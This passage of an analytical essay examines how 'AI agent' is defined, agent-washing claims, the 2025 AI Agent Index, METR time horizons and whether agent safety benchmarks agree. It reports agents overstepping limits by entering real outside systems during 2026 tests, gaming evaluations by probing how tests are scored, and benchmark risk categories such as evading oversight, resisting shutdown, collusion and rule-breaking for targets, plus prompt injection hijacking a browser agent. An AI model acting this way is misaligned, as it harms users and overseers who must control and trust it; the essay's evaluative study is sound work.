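- A team of models builds a larger program. A lead model divides up the work and the others write, test and review code, each choosing its own steps.

Anthropic's definition again depends on whether the model chooses its own steps. The European Commission describes an AI agent as something that receives and processes input from its environment and takes actions that may interact with or affect that environment. The other three definitions are described above. Some verdicts in the table require judgement.

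| Definition | Chatbot with search | Fixed refund workflow | Coding agent | Team of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Autonomous agent" (Franklin and Graesser) | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Agent" (Anthropic) | Only if the model decides when to search | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Agent" (Bent) | Probably not | No | Yes, if it keeps track of its situation between interactions | Yes, on the same condition |
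| "AI agent" (European Commission) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Agentic AI" (EDPS) | No | No | No | Yes, if it also has lasting memory |

The chatbot is the hardest case to classify. It meets part of Franklin and Graesser's definition because its search determines what it reads next, but like the payroll program, it stops after each answer and waits. It probably fails Bent's requirement of lasting effects, because looking something up doesn't change the web. The Commission gives function calls (also known as tool calls) as an example of an agent's actions. Search normally uses these calls, so the chatbot counts as an agent by the Commission's standard.

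The refund workflow is an agent only under the Commission's description, even though it is one of the three systems that can cost somebody money. Its programmers chose the steps, so it does not meet the definitions from Anthropic and Bent. It also resembles the payroll program in that paying one refund does not normally change the next complaint it reads.

Definitions of "agent" agree that the coding agent is one. The EDPS would also call it an AI agent, and the "no" in the table applies only to the phrase "agentic AI". Some of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from comparing two terms that other writers treat as one. But the ICO and the EDPS do disagree about what counts as "agentic AI". Read literally, the ICO's description covers all four systems, provided the team has tools, while the EDPS applies the term only to the team.

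Small changes to a product can also change which category it falls into. Darous mentions a desktop application that OpenAI announced in February 2026 for coordinating several coding agents. By the EDPS's definition, a programmer who switched from one agent to a coordinated pair might have moved from using AI agents to using agentic AI, even if the pair had fewer permissions.

### What a safety rule would cover

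A rule might require anyone who operates "agentic AI" to log its actions and ask a person before it does anything irreversible. With the EDPS's meaning, the rule would cover the team of models but not the coding agent, even if the coding agent could delete a customer database. The team's operator could also avoid the rule by having one model write, test and review the code in turn. With the ICO's meaning, the rule would also cover the chatbot, and supervisors would spend time checking the logs of a program that only looks things up.

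Osmond and Jego expect this kind of result. They say that current frameworks cover systems with no distinctive agentic risk and fail to govern the engineering decisions that create such risk. Researchers face a milder version of the problem. A survey of agents, such as the AI Agent Index, needs entry criteria before it can begin, and different criteria will produce different findings about how safe "agents" are.

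So far the damage to regulation is mostly hypothetical. The EDPS report is a non-binding foresight exercise, and Osmond and Jego acknowledge that no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI exists. The EU's AI Act avoids the term, so the dispute over its meaning does not determine which systems the Act covers. According to the European Commission, the Act applies to agents because they are AI systems and usually contain general-purpose models. A model's autonomy and use of tools can also help decide whether it is classed as a systemic risk, which brings extra duties.

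Osmond and Jego still find the Act inadequate. They say it relies on a system's intended purpose, but an agent chooses steps that its developer could not have foreseen. That overstates the difficulty, since they also say that an agent's permissions strictly limit its behaviour. A developer may not know the order in which an agent will use its tools, but does know which tools it has. Their point about responsibility is stronger. If a company puts somebody else's model in a loop and connects it to a live database, the company has changed what the system can do, and the Act's distinction between a system's providers and its users becomes hard to apply.

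A list of powers, modeled on Maynard's attributes for nanomaterials, would sort the four systems differently. If the rule required a log from any program that can spend money, delete files or run code without a person's approval, it would cover the refund workflow, the coding agent and the team, but not the chatbot. Even a search can do harm, though, because a chatbot that has read a customer's private emails might include details from them in a query, sending them to the search company.

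## Products sold as agents: does the label blur what systems can do?

A company shopping for an AI product usually reads its name and sales page long before learning what the product can spend, send or delete. If the name includes the word "agent", the buyer may expect a program that works through a task unaided. Selling a product as an agent when it cannot do this is called agent washing. The consulting firm Gartner (2025) described it in a June press release as rebranding existing products "without substantial agentic capabilities". Its examples were chatbots, AI assistants and robotic process automation, software that repeats a fixed series of steps, such as copying figures from invoices into an accounts program.

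Renaming a product is not by itself agent washing. If a vendor's "virtual assistant" already booked travel without help, "agent" would be a more accurate name.

### Gartner's 130 vendors

In the same release, Gartner estimated that "only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors are real". Even if "thousands" means just 2,000, more than nine in ten vendors would not count as real. But Gartner did not name the 130 or explain its criteria for a real vendor. It also counted vendors rather than products, so it is unclear how it would classify a company that sells both working agents and renamed chatbots. The press repeated the figure anyway, for example in Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025).

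Gartner also predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Projects that use genuine agents can fail for any of these reasons, so cancellations would not by themselves show that products were mislabeled. Gartner analyst Anushree Verma said that most of the projects were early experiments, which companies run partly to find out which ideas to drop. Judging whether 40% is high would require a cancellation rate for other new software.

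In 2026 Gartner continued to both warn about agents and promote them. In April it offered businesses six steps for avoiding "sprawl" as they adopt more agents, according to *Gartner Predicts AI Agent Sprawl and Outlines Prevention Steps* (Mousicos, 2026). Computer Weekly's *Gartner declares ‘agentic AI’ the next step function* (2026) appeared in June. In August an analyst at Gartner Japan was still using the forecast that 40% of agentic AI projects will be cancelled by the end of 2027, according to DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026).

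Gartner earns money both from promoting agentic AI and from warning about its failures. Its 2025 release directed clients to a report on avoiding failure with agentic AI, offered other readers a free guide to seizing the "opportunity", and advertised five conferences. It also called agentic AI a leap forward and predicted that it would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028. This commercial interest is a reason to want to see the method behind the estimate of 130, though it does not make the estimate wrong.

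Gartner's own use of the terms also varies. In June 2025, it forecast that 33% of business applications would include agentic AI by 2028. In August, Gartner (2025) forecast that up to 40% would include "task-specific agents" by 2026. If the share does reach 40%, the June forecast can be right only if companies later remove some of those agents or if some don't count as agentic AI. Gartner also wrote in August that adding task specialization turns an assistant into an agent, which a vendor accused of agent washing could cite in its defence, although Gartner added that such agents can perform complex tasks from start to finish.

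### What US authorities have punished

American regulators have acted against false claims about AI, but those claims were more specific than a label like "agent". In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a total of $400,000 over misleading statements about their use of AI. That September, the Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer.

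The case most like agent washing involves Nate, a shopping app that was supposed to complete online purchases with AI. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged its founder with defrauding investors, alleging that workers in the Philippines had completed the purchases by hand.

A court can establish whether a person or a program made a purchase. It would have more trouble deciding whether a product is an agent, because the seller could choose from several published definitions, at least one of which covers even a fixed workflow. Calling a product an agent is therefore safer for a seller than promising precisely what it can do, and a lack of prosecutions over the word would be weak evidence that it rarely misleads buyers.

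### How the AI Agent Index chose 30 systems

A more informative check is to write down what an agent must be able to do and compare products with the list. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, did this for products available at the end of 2025. They took four properties from earlier research and set a bar for each:

- Autonomy. The system must make consequential decisions without constant input. On a scale of five levels, from a user who directs everything to a user who only watches, it must reach at least the second, where user and agent plan and carry out the work together.
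- Goal complexity. It must reliably make at least three tool calls by itself, starting from a general request rather than step-by-step instructions.
- Environmental interaction. It must be able to change things on a computer, not just read them, and to choose its own tools.
- Generality. It must cope with vague instructions and adapt to new tasks related to its usual ones. Staufer and colleagues set no number here, so this property depends most on judgement.

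A system had to meet all four requirements, which are not very demanding. A program that looks up an order, checks the returns policy and issues a refund has already made three tool calls. But the requirements exclude a chatbot that can only search, because it changes nothing, and a fixed refund workflow, because it does not choose its tools.

Staufer and colleagues selected 30 systems from 95 candidates. Their criteria included prominence and practicality, which have nothing to do with whether a product deserves to be called an agent, so a product's exclusion doesn't show that it was falsely sold as one.

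| Requirement | What it excludes | Does exclusion suggest a false label? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, goal complexity and environmental interaction (all required) | Systems that need constant direction, cannot plan or can only read | Often |
| Generality (required) | Systems that do one narrow job | Not necessarily, since a narrow system can still act by itself |
| Prominence (any one of: 10,000 searches or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub; a developer worth $1 billion; a developer in certain transparency or safety schemes) | Capable agents from small, little-known companies | No |
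| Public availability (required) | Internal tools and limited previews | No |
| Ready to use (required) | Kits that only programmers can turn into an agent | No |
| General purpose (required) | Agents that only write code or only analyse legal documents | No |

Staufer and colleagues excluded GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, for being too narrow. They published the full list of candidates, but not how many failed each requirement. They also merged some products from the same company into a single entry, which lowered the count without excluding anything.

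The 95 candidates were not a fair sample of products sold as agents either. Staufer and colleagues found them by asking AI chatbots for the most significant agents, and several of their prompts specified systems that were "actually agentic, not just AI chatbots", so the most dubious products probably never reached the list. They cross-checked the list against a website that has more than 600 "agentic" systems and products. Testing a random sample of those against the first three properties would give a rough rate of false labeling.

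Comparing the Index with its predecessor is equally risky. The 2024 edition covered 67 systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Develop an AI Agent Index to Inform Governance of Agentic Systems*. The number fell to 30 because the criteria became stricter, not because agents disappeared. In 2024 and 2025, developers released 24 of the 30 or gave them major agentic features.

Salesforce's Agentforce brand is among the 30. Salesforce had renamed a data library after it without changing what the library did, but customers can also use Agentforce to build agents that meet all four requirements.

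### What developers publish about safety

Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each system, 240 fields in all, and found nothing public for 135 of them (56%). The share of empty fields was highest for business platforms (66%), followed by agents that operate a web browser (60%) and chat applications (44%).

Some of the gaps may only mean that a product has had no known incidents, since one of the eight fields records them. Eight of the 30 products had a reported incident or security concern, so this could explain as many as 22 of the gaps. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the only product with information in all eight fields, including an entry for a cyber espionage campaign.

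Most developers had not published safety evaluations of the agent itself, as opposed to the language model inside it. Staufer and colleagues credit four systems with such evaluations: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be too high. Claude Code's entry relies on an Anthropic model's safety document, which has a section on misuse of agents, and elsewhere in the paper Staufer and colleagues say that only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have a dedicated safety document. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* adds that 13 of the 30 systems operate at the highest levels of autonomy, and nine of those have no published evaluation of the agent.

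These gaps cannot be blamed on the word "agent", because companies might publish just as little about products they called assistants. Some may also have run tests they kept private, and only four developers sent substantive comments when Staufer and colleagues asked for corrections.

Staufer and colleagues compiled the Index from public documents and demonstrations and did not test how the products behaved. This limitation matters more for agent washing, because a product might have passed if its vendor's documentation exaggerated what it could do.

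Staufer and colleagues found that a single product can operate at very different levels of autonomy. ChatGPT can answer a question and wait, or it can take actions on websites for the user. The researchers warn that people may not anticipate when a request will have real consequences. A person must be involved while a business designs an agent on HubSpot's Breeze platform, but the finished agent can run automatically whenever a customer record changes. "Agent" is an accurate name for both products, but a safety researcher can't tell from it which settings to test.

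### What adding ".com" did to share prices

The best evidence for the effect of a name alone comes from the stock market of the late 1990s. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau studied 95 companies that changed to Internet-style names, such as those ending in ".com", between June 1998 and July 1999. They measured each company's abnormal return around the announcement, which is the difference between what its shares earned and a benchmark for what they would otherwise have earned.

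The abnormal returns added up to about 74% over the ten days around the announcement. If the benchmark had not moved, a company worth $10 million would have ended up worth about $17.4 million. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau found no sign that the gains faded afterwards.

A company might change its name because it is moving its business online, so investors could be responding to the new business rather than the name. The researchers therefore compared companies with different levels of involvement in the Internet. The effect was similar for all of them, so investors seem to have rewarded the name even when the company had little involvement. This evidence is stronger than Wang's finding that press coverage of a fashionable technology improved companies' reputations, because a name change has a date and share prices react within days.

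The effect may not carry over to people who buy or test agents. An investor can know that a company's name doesn't reflect what it does and still buy the shares, expecting to sell them at a higher price. A shop that buys a customer-service agent has to use it, and will notice fairly soon if the agent cannot issue refunds. The study is therefore most relevant to investors in companies that sell agents, less relevant to customers, and least relevant to safety researchers, who can examine the system before they choose their tests. It also covers a period when Internet shares were rising fast, and the same name change might have had little effect in a calmer market.

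### Longer tasks, same name

Measurements show that agents are not mostly marketing, though stories about empty labels can give that impression. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests them on tasks, largely in software, that it has also timed skilled people doing. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon may take much less than two hours to finish a two-hour task.

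Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold in a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers.

The growth rate is more certain than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn a 27-hour horizon into one of about 12 or 62 hours.

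Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier progress less impressive, but the growth since March 2025 has been on tasks that take people more than 30 minutes.

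A more serious limitation is that METR's longest time horizons come from work that a computer can grade. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. METR also asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

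*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The projected horizon, the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, is 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is only about 18 months of progress. That estimate assumes that horizons on real work grow as fast as those on METR's tasks, but Naam points out that OpenAI's grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October 2026. Performance on real work may therefore lag by years, but the label "agent" still describes systems that do some of that work.

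METR tests models rather than the products that companies build from them, so a 27-hour horizon does not confirm any particular vendor's claims. But almost all the products in the Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A vendor can replace last year's model with this year's without renaming the product, so a product that was barely an agent in 2025 may fit the label in 2026. Verma's judgement that current models could not achieve complex business goals by themselves also dates from June 2025. Even if Gartner's count of 130 was right then, it is not a reliable estimate for the market now.

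### Overrating weak products and dismissing strong ones

A loose label can mislead in two directions, and the more familiar is overrating a weak product. Suppose the shop buys an "agent" that is really a script with access to the payment system. The manager assumes it will notice when one customer claims for five broken kettles in a week and stops checking the refunds, but the script pays every claim. A test of the program's intelligence alone would miss this risk, because the damage comes from giving a weak program the permissions of a strong one.

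The opposite mistake is to dismiss a capable product. Another manager reads that only 130 vendors are real, concludes that "agent" is a sales word for "chatbot", and lets staff use a browser agent while logged in to their work accounts. In the Index, browser agents have some of the highest levels of autonomy, and users of some cannot easily intervene once a task has started. In 2025 security researchers showed that hidden instructions on a web page could hijack Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent. The manager doesn't ask about such attacks because testing a chatbot for them seems pointless.

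Dismissing a strong product seems worse for safety research than mistaking a weak one for an agent. A researcher who overrates a weak product will probably waste some time but discover the error when she tests it. If she dismisses a strong product, she never runs the test that would correct her.

People can also underestimate agents when no misleading word is involved. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, one new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about 5 for a model released roughly ten weeks earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally because the plausible range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November figure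 of 27 hours was close to her original guess, but it came from a different set of tasks. Cotra studies these measurements closely and still revised her view sharply within two months, which suggests that the pace of change is enough to explain a good deal of confusion about what agents can do.

### Does the label pass the three conditions?

Some products have changed more in name than in content. Salesforce's data library is a documented case, and Gartner is probably right that there are many others. But Gartner has not published a method for its estimate of how many, and the Index was not designed to estimate the number. The word "agent" describes what the 30 products in the Index can do, at least according to their documentation.

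It is less clear whether people respond to the name "agent". Investors in the 1990s did respond to ".com". In a Gartner poll of 3,412 people who attended a webinar in January 2025, 19% said their organization had invested significantly in agentic AI, and another 42% said it had invested conservatively. These organizations may have been paying for the name or for the technology. Researchers could separate the two by showing buyers product descriptions that differ only in whether they include the word "agent", especially if they also asked buyers which permissions they would grant.

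The case that the result was worse is the weakest of the three. The prosecutions suggest that exaggerated claims about AI can cost investors and customers money, but those claims were specific and would have been false whatever the products were called. Gartner's 40% is a forecast, and a cancelled experiment is not necessarily a loss. The label would harm safety research only if it led researchers to run the wrong test, misapply a result or overlook a dangerous product. The lack of safety information in the Index makes such mistakes easier, but there is no documented case in which the label caused one.

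## Safety benchmarks for agents: do they measure the same thing?

Few developers publish safety tests of their own agents, so anyone comparing agents depends heavily on benchmarks that other researchers have built. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) found only two safety benchmarks for agents from 2023 but 40 by early 2026. If these benchmarks disagree about which model is safest, a company can quote whichever one makes its product look safest, and researchers cannot combine their results. Nanotoxicologists had the same problem when laboratories used incompatible methods. The word "agent" could contribute to this problem if it leads people to treat very different tests as measures of one property.

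### Forty benchmarks and ten risks

The survey included only benchmarks that test systems that use tools, run code or interact with an environment. Each benchmark also had to measure safety and give enough detail for others to repeat the test. Seventeen of the 40 benchmarks had passed peer review. Li and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by the main risks they address, and some address more than one.

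| Risk | What goes wrong | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct misuse | A user asks the agent to do harm, and it does | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | The agent obeys instructions hidden in something it reads | 5 |
| Tool misuse | The plan is harmless, but the agent carries it out badly, for example by paying the wrong account | 5 |
| Goal misalignment | The agent breaks rules to reach its target | 4 |
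| Multi-agent risks | Agents collude, leak information or spread each other's errors | 9 |
| Memory and state | Someone corrupts the agent's memory, or the agent loses an important instruction | 7 |
| Environment | The agent damages physical surroundings or wider networks of software | 3 |
| Autonomy and control | The agent evades oversight or resists being shut down | 6 |
| Privacy | The agent exposes personal or secret data | 6 |
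| Robustness | The agent acts on invented facts, or is safe only under some wordings of a request | 0 |

Seven benchmarks touch on robustness, but none has it as a main subject. The counts are approximate, because one researcher assigned the categories and nobody repeated the work independently. Three language models looked for mistakes in the finished table, but this is a weaker check than independent repetition because they could see the categories the researcher had assigned.

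The survey also uses the word "agent" broadly. Two of the 40 benchmarks, PoisonedRAG and SafeRAG, test systems that retrieve documents and answer questions from them. Under several current definitions, such a system is a chatbot with search rather than an agent. A stricter definition would shorten the list slightly, but the growth since 2023 would still be steep.

### Six ways in which the tests differ

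Two benchmarks for the same risk can still work very differently. Li and colleagues compare the 40 on six points:

- Source of the danger. In 13 benchmarks it is malicious material in the agent's surroundings, in nine it is other agents, and in four it is a user with a harmful request. Eight use pressure from the task itself, such as a sales target, and six examine the agent's own tendencies.
- Realism. In 34 benchmarks the agent works with structured or imitation tools in an isolated setting. Four use real tools inside a sealed-off computer environment, one uses live websites, and in one a language model makes up the tools' responses.
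- Powers. In 26 the agent has a fixed set of tools. Seven allow open-ended tools such as a command line, six let it plan with a lasting memory, and one allows only text.
- Scoring. Fixed rules decide the result in 28, a language model acts as judge in seven, and the rest use a mixture or human-written marking guides.
- Type of failure. Sixteen look for a single forbidden action, ten for a harmful result, 11 for a pattern across many scenarios and three for a hidden disposition to behave badly.
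- Usefulness. Twenty-four measure only safety, so an agent that refuses every request could get a perfect score. The other 16 also measure in some way whether the agent does its job.

Li and colleagues conclude that the field concentrates on dangers from outside the agent. Twenty-six benchmarks test threats from attackers, harmful users and other agents, while six test the agent's own tendencies, such as scheming or resisting shutdown. The imbalance looks smaller if one adds to those six the eight benchmarks that rely on pressure from the task, since an agent that breaks the law to meet a sales target also reveals something about its goals. All six benchmarks of the agent's own tendencies date from 2025 or 2026, so the gap may be closing.

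They also argue that agents behave unsafely more often in more realistic tests, but OpenAgentSafety and ToolEmu differ in their tasks and models as well as in their realism. In OpenAgentSafety, which uses real tools, agents behaved unsafely in 50–86% of the vulnerable tasks even when users asked for nothing harmful. In ToolEmu, where a language model imitates the tools, the figure for the safest agent was 23.9%. Realism may well matter, but showing that would require running the same tasks in both settings.

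### Twelve models on four benchmarks

Li and colleagues then ran an experiment with 12 models that were current in early 2026. They used four benchmarks:

- AgentHarm contains harmful requests that take several steps to carry out, such as fraud. Each model attempted 50.
- AgentDojo hides an attacker's instructions in the data of ordinary tasks, such as banking and travel. Each model faced 50 attacks in each setting it completed.
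- InjecAgent also tests hidden instructions. The researchers chose 50 cases with a stronger form of attack, because the basic form almost never worked on most of the models.
- ODCV-Bench has 40 workplace scenarios in which an agent can reach its target by breaking an ethical or legal constraint. Each scenario comes in two versions, one that orders the agent to achieve the result and one that only rewards it for doing so. Two of the survey's authors helped to create this benchmark.

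The table gives the share of unsafe results, from 0 to 1, so lower is safer.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
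| Minimax M2.7 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 broke the fewest constraints on ODCV-Bench, yet hidden instructions on AgentDojo succeeded against it essentially every time. Llama 4 Maverick did far worse than any other model on InjecAgent but was second best on ODCV-Bench. A developer who checked only one benchmark could pick a model that ranks last on another.

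### How Kendall's W measures agreement

Li and colleagues used Kendall's W to measure how well the benchmarks agree overall, which a few striking reversals cannot show. This statistic summarizes the agreement between several rankings in one number, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when every model has the same rank total.

Suppose *m* benchmarks each rank *n* models. Add up each model's ranks, subtract the average total from each model's total, square the differences and add them together to get *S*. Then:

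W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here is an example with three benchmarks and four models, where rank 1 is the safest. The totals average 7.5.

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Total | Squared difference from 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 12.25 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2.25 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 2.25 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 12.25 |

The last column adds up to S = 29, so W = (12 × 29) / (9 × 60) = 0.64. If all three benchmarks had ranked the models in the order A, B, C, D, the totals would have been 3, 6, 9 and 12, giving S = 45 and W = 1.

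Unrelated rankings usually give a W above 0, because some models rank low on several benchmarks by chance. The average W for *m* unrelated rankings is 1/m, which is 0.33 for three benchmarks and 0.25 for four.

### Interpreting a W of 0.10

Li and colleagues report W = 0.10 and p = 0.94, calculated from four rankings of the 11 models with complete results. They excluded Llama 4 Maverick because they could not finish its AgentHarm test.

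They describe this W of 0.10 as near zero and the rankings as essentially unrelated, but unrelated rankings would have an average W of 0.25, so these agree slightly less than chance would usually produce. A W of 0.10 corresponds to an average correlation of −0.20 between pairs of benchmarks. The p-value means that about 94% of sets of unrelated rankings would agree at least this much. The experiment therefore found no sign of agreement, but that does not prove that the benchmarks measure independent things.

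One reason for caution is the small sample. With four rankings of 11 models, W has to reach about 0.46 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and benchmarks with a modest but real tendency to agree would often fall short of that.

The rankings are also unreliable. On AgentHarm, the models in joint first place had 2 failures in 50 and those in joint seventh had 6, a gap that another 50 tasks could easily reverse. InjecAgent hardly ranks the models, since ten of the 11 tie at zero. Recalculating W from the published scores, which Li and colleagues rounded to two decimals, gives about 0.15, or 0.19 with the standard correction for ties. Rounding and the handling of ties may explain why their figure is lower. All three values are below 0.25, so the conclusion stays the same.

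The AgentDojo results matter more. Attacks succeeded essentially every time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the same three models resisted all 50 attacks on InjecAgent, which tests the same risk. Li and colleagues attribute this to the models being highly capable agents that follow every instruction, including the attacker's, and note that AgentDojo ranked the models similarly in four of its five settings. But a fault in the set-up or scoring would affect every setting alike. If AgentDojo's ranking were reversed, the published scores would give a W of about 0.56, which is significant agreement. Nothing in the paper shows that such a fault occurred, but the headline result depends so heavily on this one benchmark that somebody should rerun it.

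*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how small samples mislead. With seven models, the benchmarks AgentHarm and R-Judge seemed to rank models in opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. In a quarter of repeated random draws of seven models from the 18, the correlation was at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative.

Their larger sample still supports the main point that one safety score cannot substitute for another. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm but the worst at recognizing harmless behaviour on R-Judge, where it labelled nearly every harmless record unsafe. The researchers also estimated how much the rankings would change with different test items, and found that this could not explain why the rankings disagreed.

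### Different tests or a misleading name?

The four benchmarks in the experiment could disagree even if each works well, because they have at least three different constructs. A construct is the property a test is meant to measure, as distinct from the score it produces. In the shop, one agent might refuse to help a customer commit fraud but obey an instruction hidden in a complaint, while another might do the reverse. A good test of fraud and a good test of hidden instructions should then rank the two agents differently.

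The results that Li and colleagues call contradictory conflict only if one reads each score as a measure of "agent safety" in general. Wang and colleagues say they did not expect the benchmarks to agree and that disagreement does not make any of them invalid. The name "agent safety" can still do harm if a buyer or an official assumes that a good score on one benchmark covers what the others measure.

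Some evidence suggests that what a benchmark measures matters more than its name. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a chatbot test that combines forbidden questions from StrongREJECT with tricks for getting round a model's refusals. Both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, and their scores had a correlation of 0.72 after the researchers adjusted for the models' general knowledge. The unadjusted correlation between AgentHarm and InjecAgent was −0.33. Grouping tests by the word "agent" would therefore put AgentHarm with InjecAgent and leave out the chatbot test, whose results are closer to AgentHarm's.

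The 0.72 figure comes from only 19 models, and its plausible range is 0.17 to 0.97. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent model can appear safe. This may make AgentHarm less like a chatbot test when the models are weak.

Another explanation is that the field is young. Of the 45 entries in the survey, which include five related resources such as R-Judge, 26 leave out basic facts like the number of tasks or tools. Researchers may settle on common methods as they gain experience, although safety tests for chatbots are older and still lack them.

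### Safety tests without the agent label

If the word "agent" caused the inconsistency, benchmarks that don't use it should be more consistent. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks of all kinds and found that 79% reduce safety to a pass or failure rate. Only 38% base their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Thirty-six benchmarks distinguish between more and less serious harm, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for where they draw the lines.

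These weaknesses closely resemble the ones in the agent survey, but the comparison is imperfect because the 210 include some tests of agents, such as MACHIAVELLI, which is also among the 40. Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks without running models on all of them, so we can't tell from their review whether the benchmarks rank models the same way.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of which concern safety. They left out any benchmark that needs more than a single exchange, which excludes tests of agents working through a task. They then set aside eight of the 56 because these did not separate the models well or had formatting problems. They grouped the rest by what each is supposed to measure and checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models alike.

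Benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning mostly agreed with each other, but benchmarks of the same safety concept often did not. Correlations were frequently close to zero or negative for bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content. This is stronger evidence of inconsistency than the agent experiment provides, because the tests that disagreed were supposed to measure the same thing.

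Having a language model mark the answers in both benchmarks predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. Desai and colleagues got much the same results for models released before and after October 2024, so agreement between benchmarks does not seem to be improving as models get better. They do not take weak agreement as proof of poor design, since a concept like bias may have several separate parts. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) had also found earlier that widely used tests of bias rank the same models differently.

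Safety benchmarks can agree when the harm is concrete. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) compared five chatbot benchmarks whose categories all come from AI companies' usage policies. They ran 13 models on every benchmark's questions and scored the answers with every benchmark's method. The benchmarks' rankings of the models had an average correlation of 0.84 for fraud. For privacy, the average was only 0.29, perhaps because people disagree about when an explanation becomes harmful help.

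The choice of scoring method tended to change the results more than the choice of questions, although Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this finding suggestive because the sample was small. On the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, the original method marked 97% of answers as unsafe, while the other four methods marked between 12% and 45% of answers to the same questions as unsafe.

Tests without the agent label are therefore inconsistent too, and removing the label from agent benchmarks would probably not make them agree. The fairest comparison would run the same large set of models on several agent benchmarks for one risk and several chatbot benchmarks for a similar risk, but nobody has made it. AgentDojo and InjecAgent are an obvious pair of agent benchmarks for hidden instructions, but InjecAgent no longer distinguishes between most new models, and Wang and colleagues had AgentDojo results for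 only five models.

### Would the benchmarks have caught the incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents under test entered real outside systems. METR published an investigation of one such case in August, and Anthropic published an assessment of four others in September. Anthropic judged that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In the case METR investigated, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

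ODCV-Bench measures whether an agent breaks a constraint to reach its target, and the benchmarks for autonomy and control cover evading oversight and covert sabotage. But almost all of the 40 benchmarks use isolated settings, where actions have no real consequences. A good score in these settings is weak evidence that an agent would notice that a supposed simulation was real, and stop.

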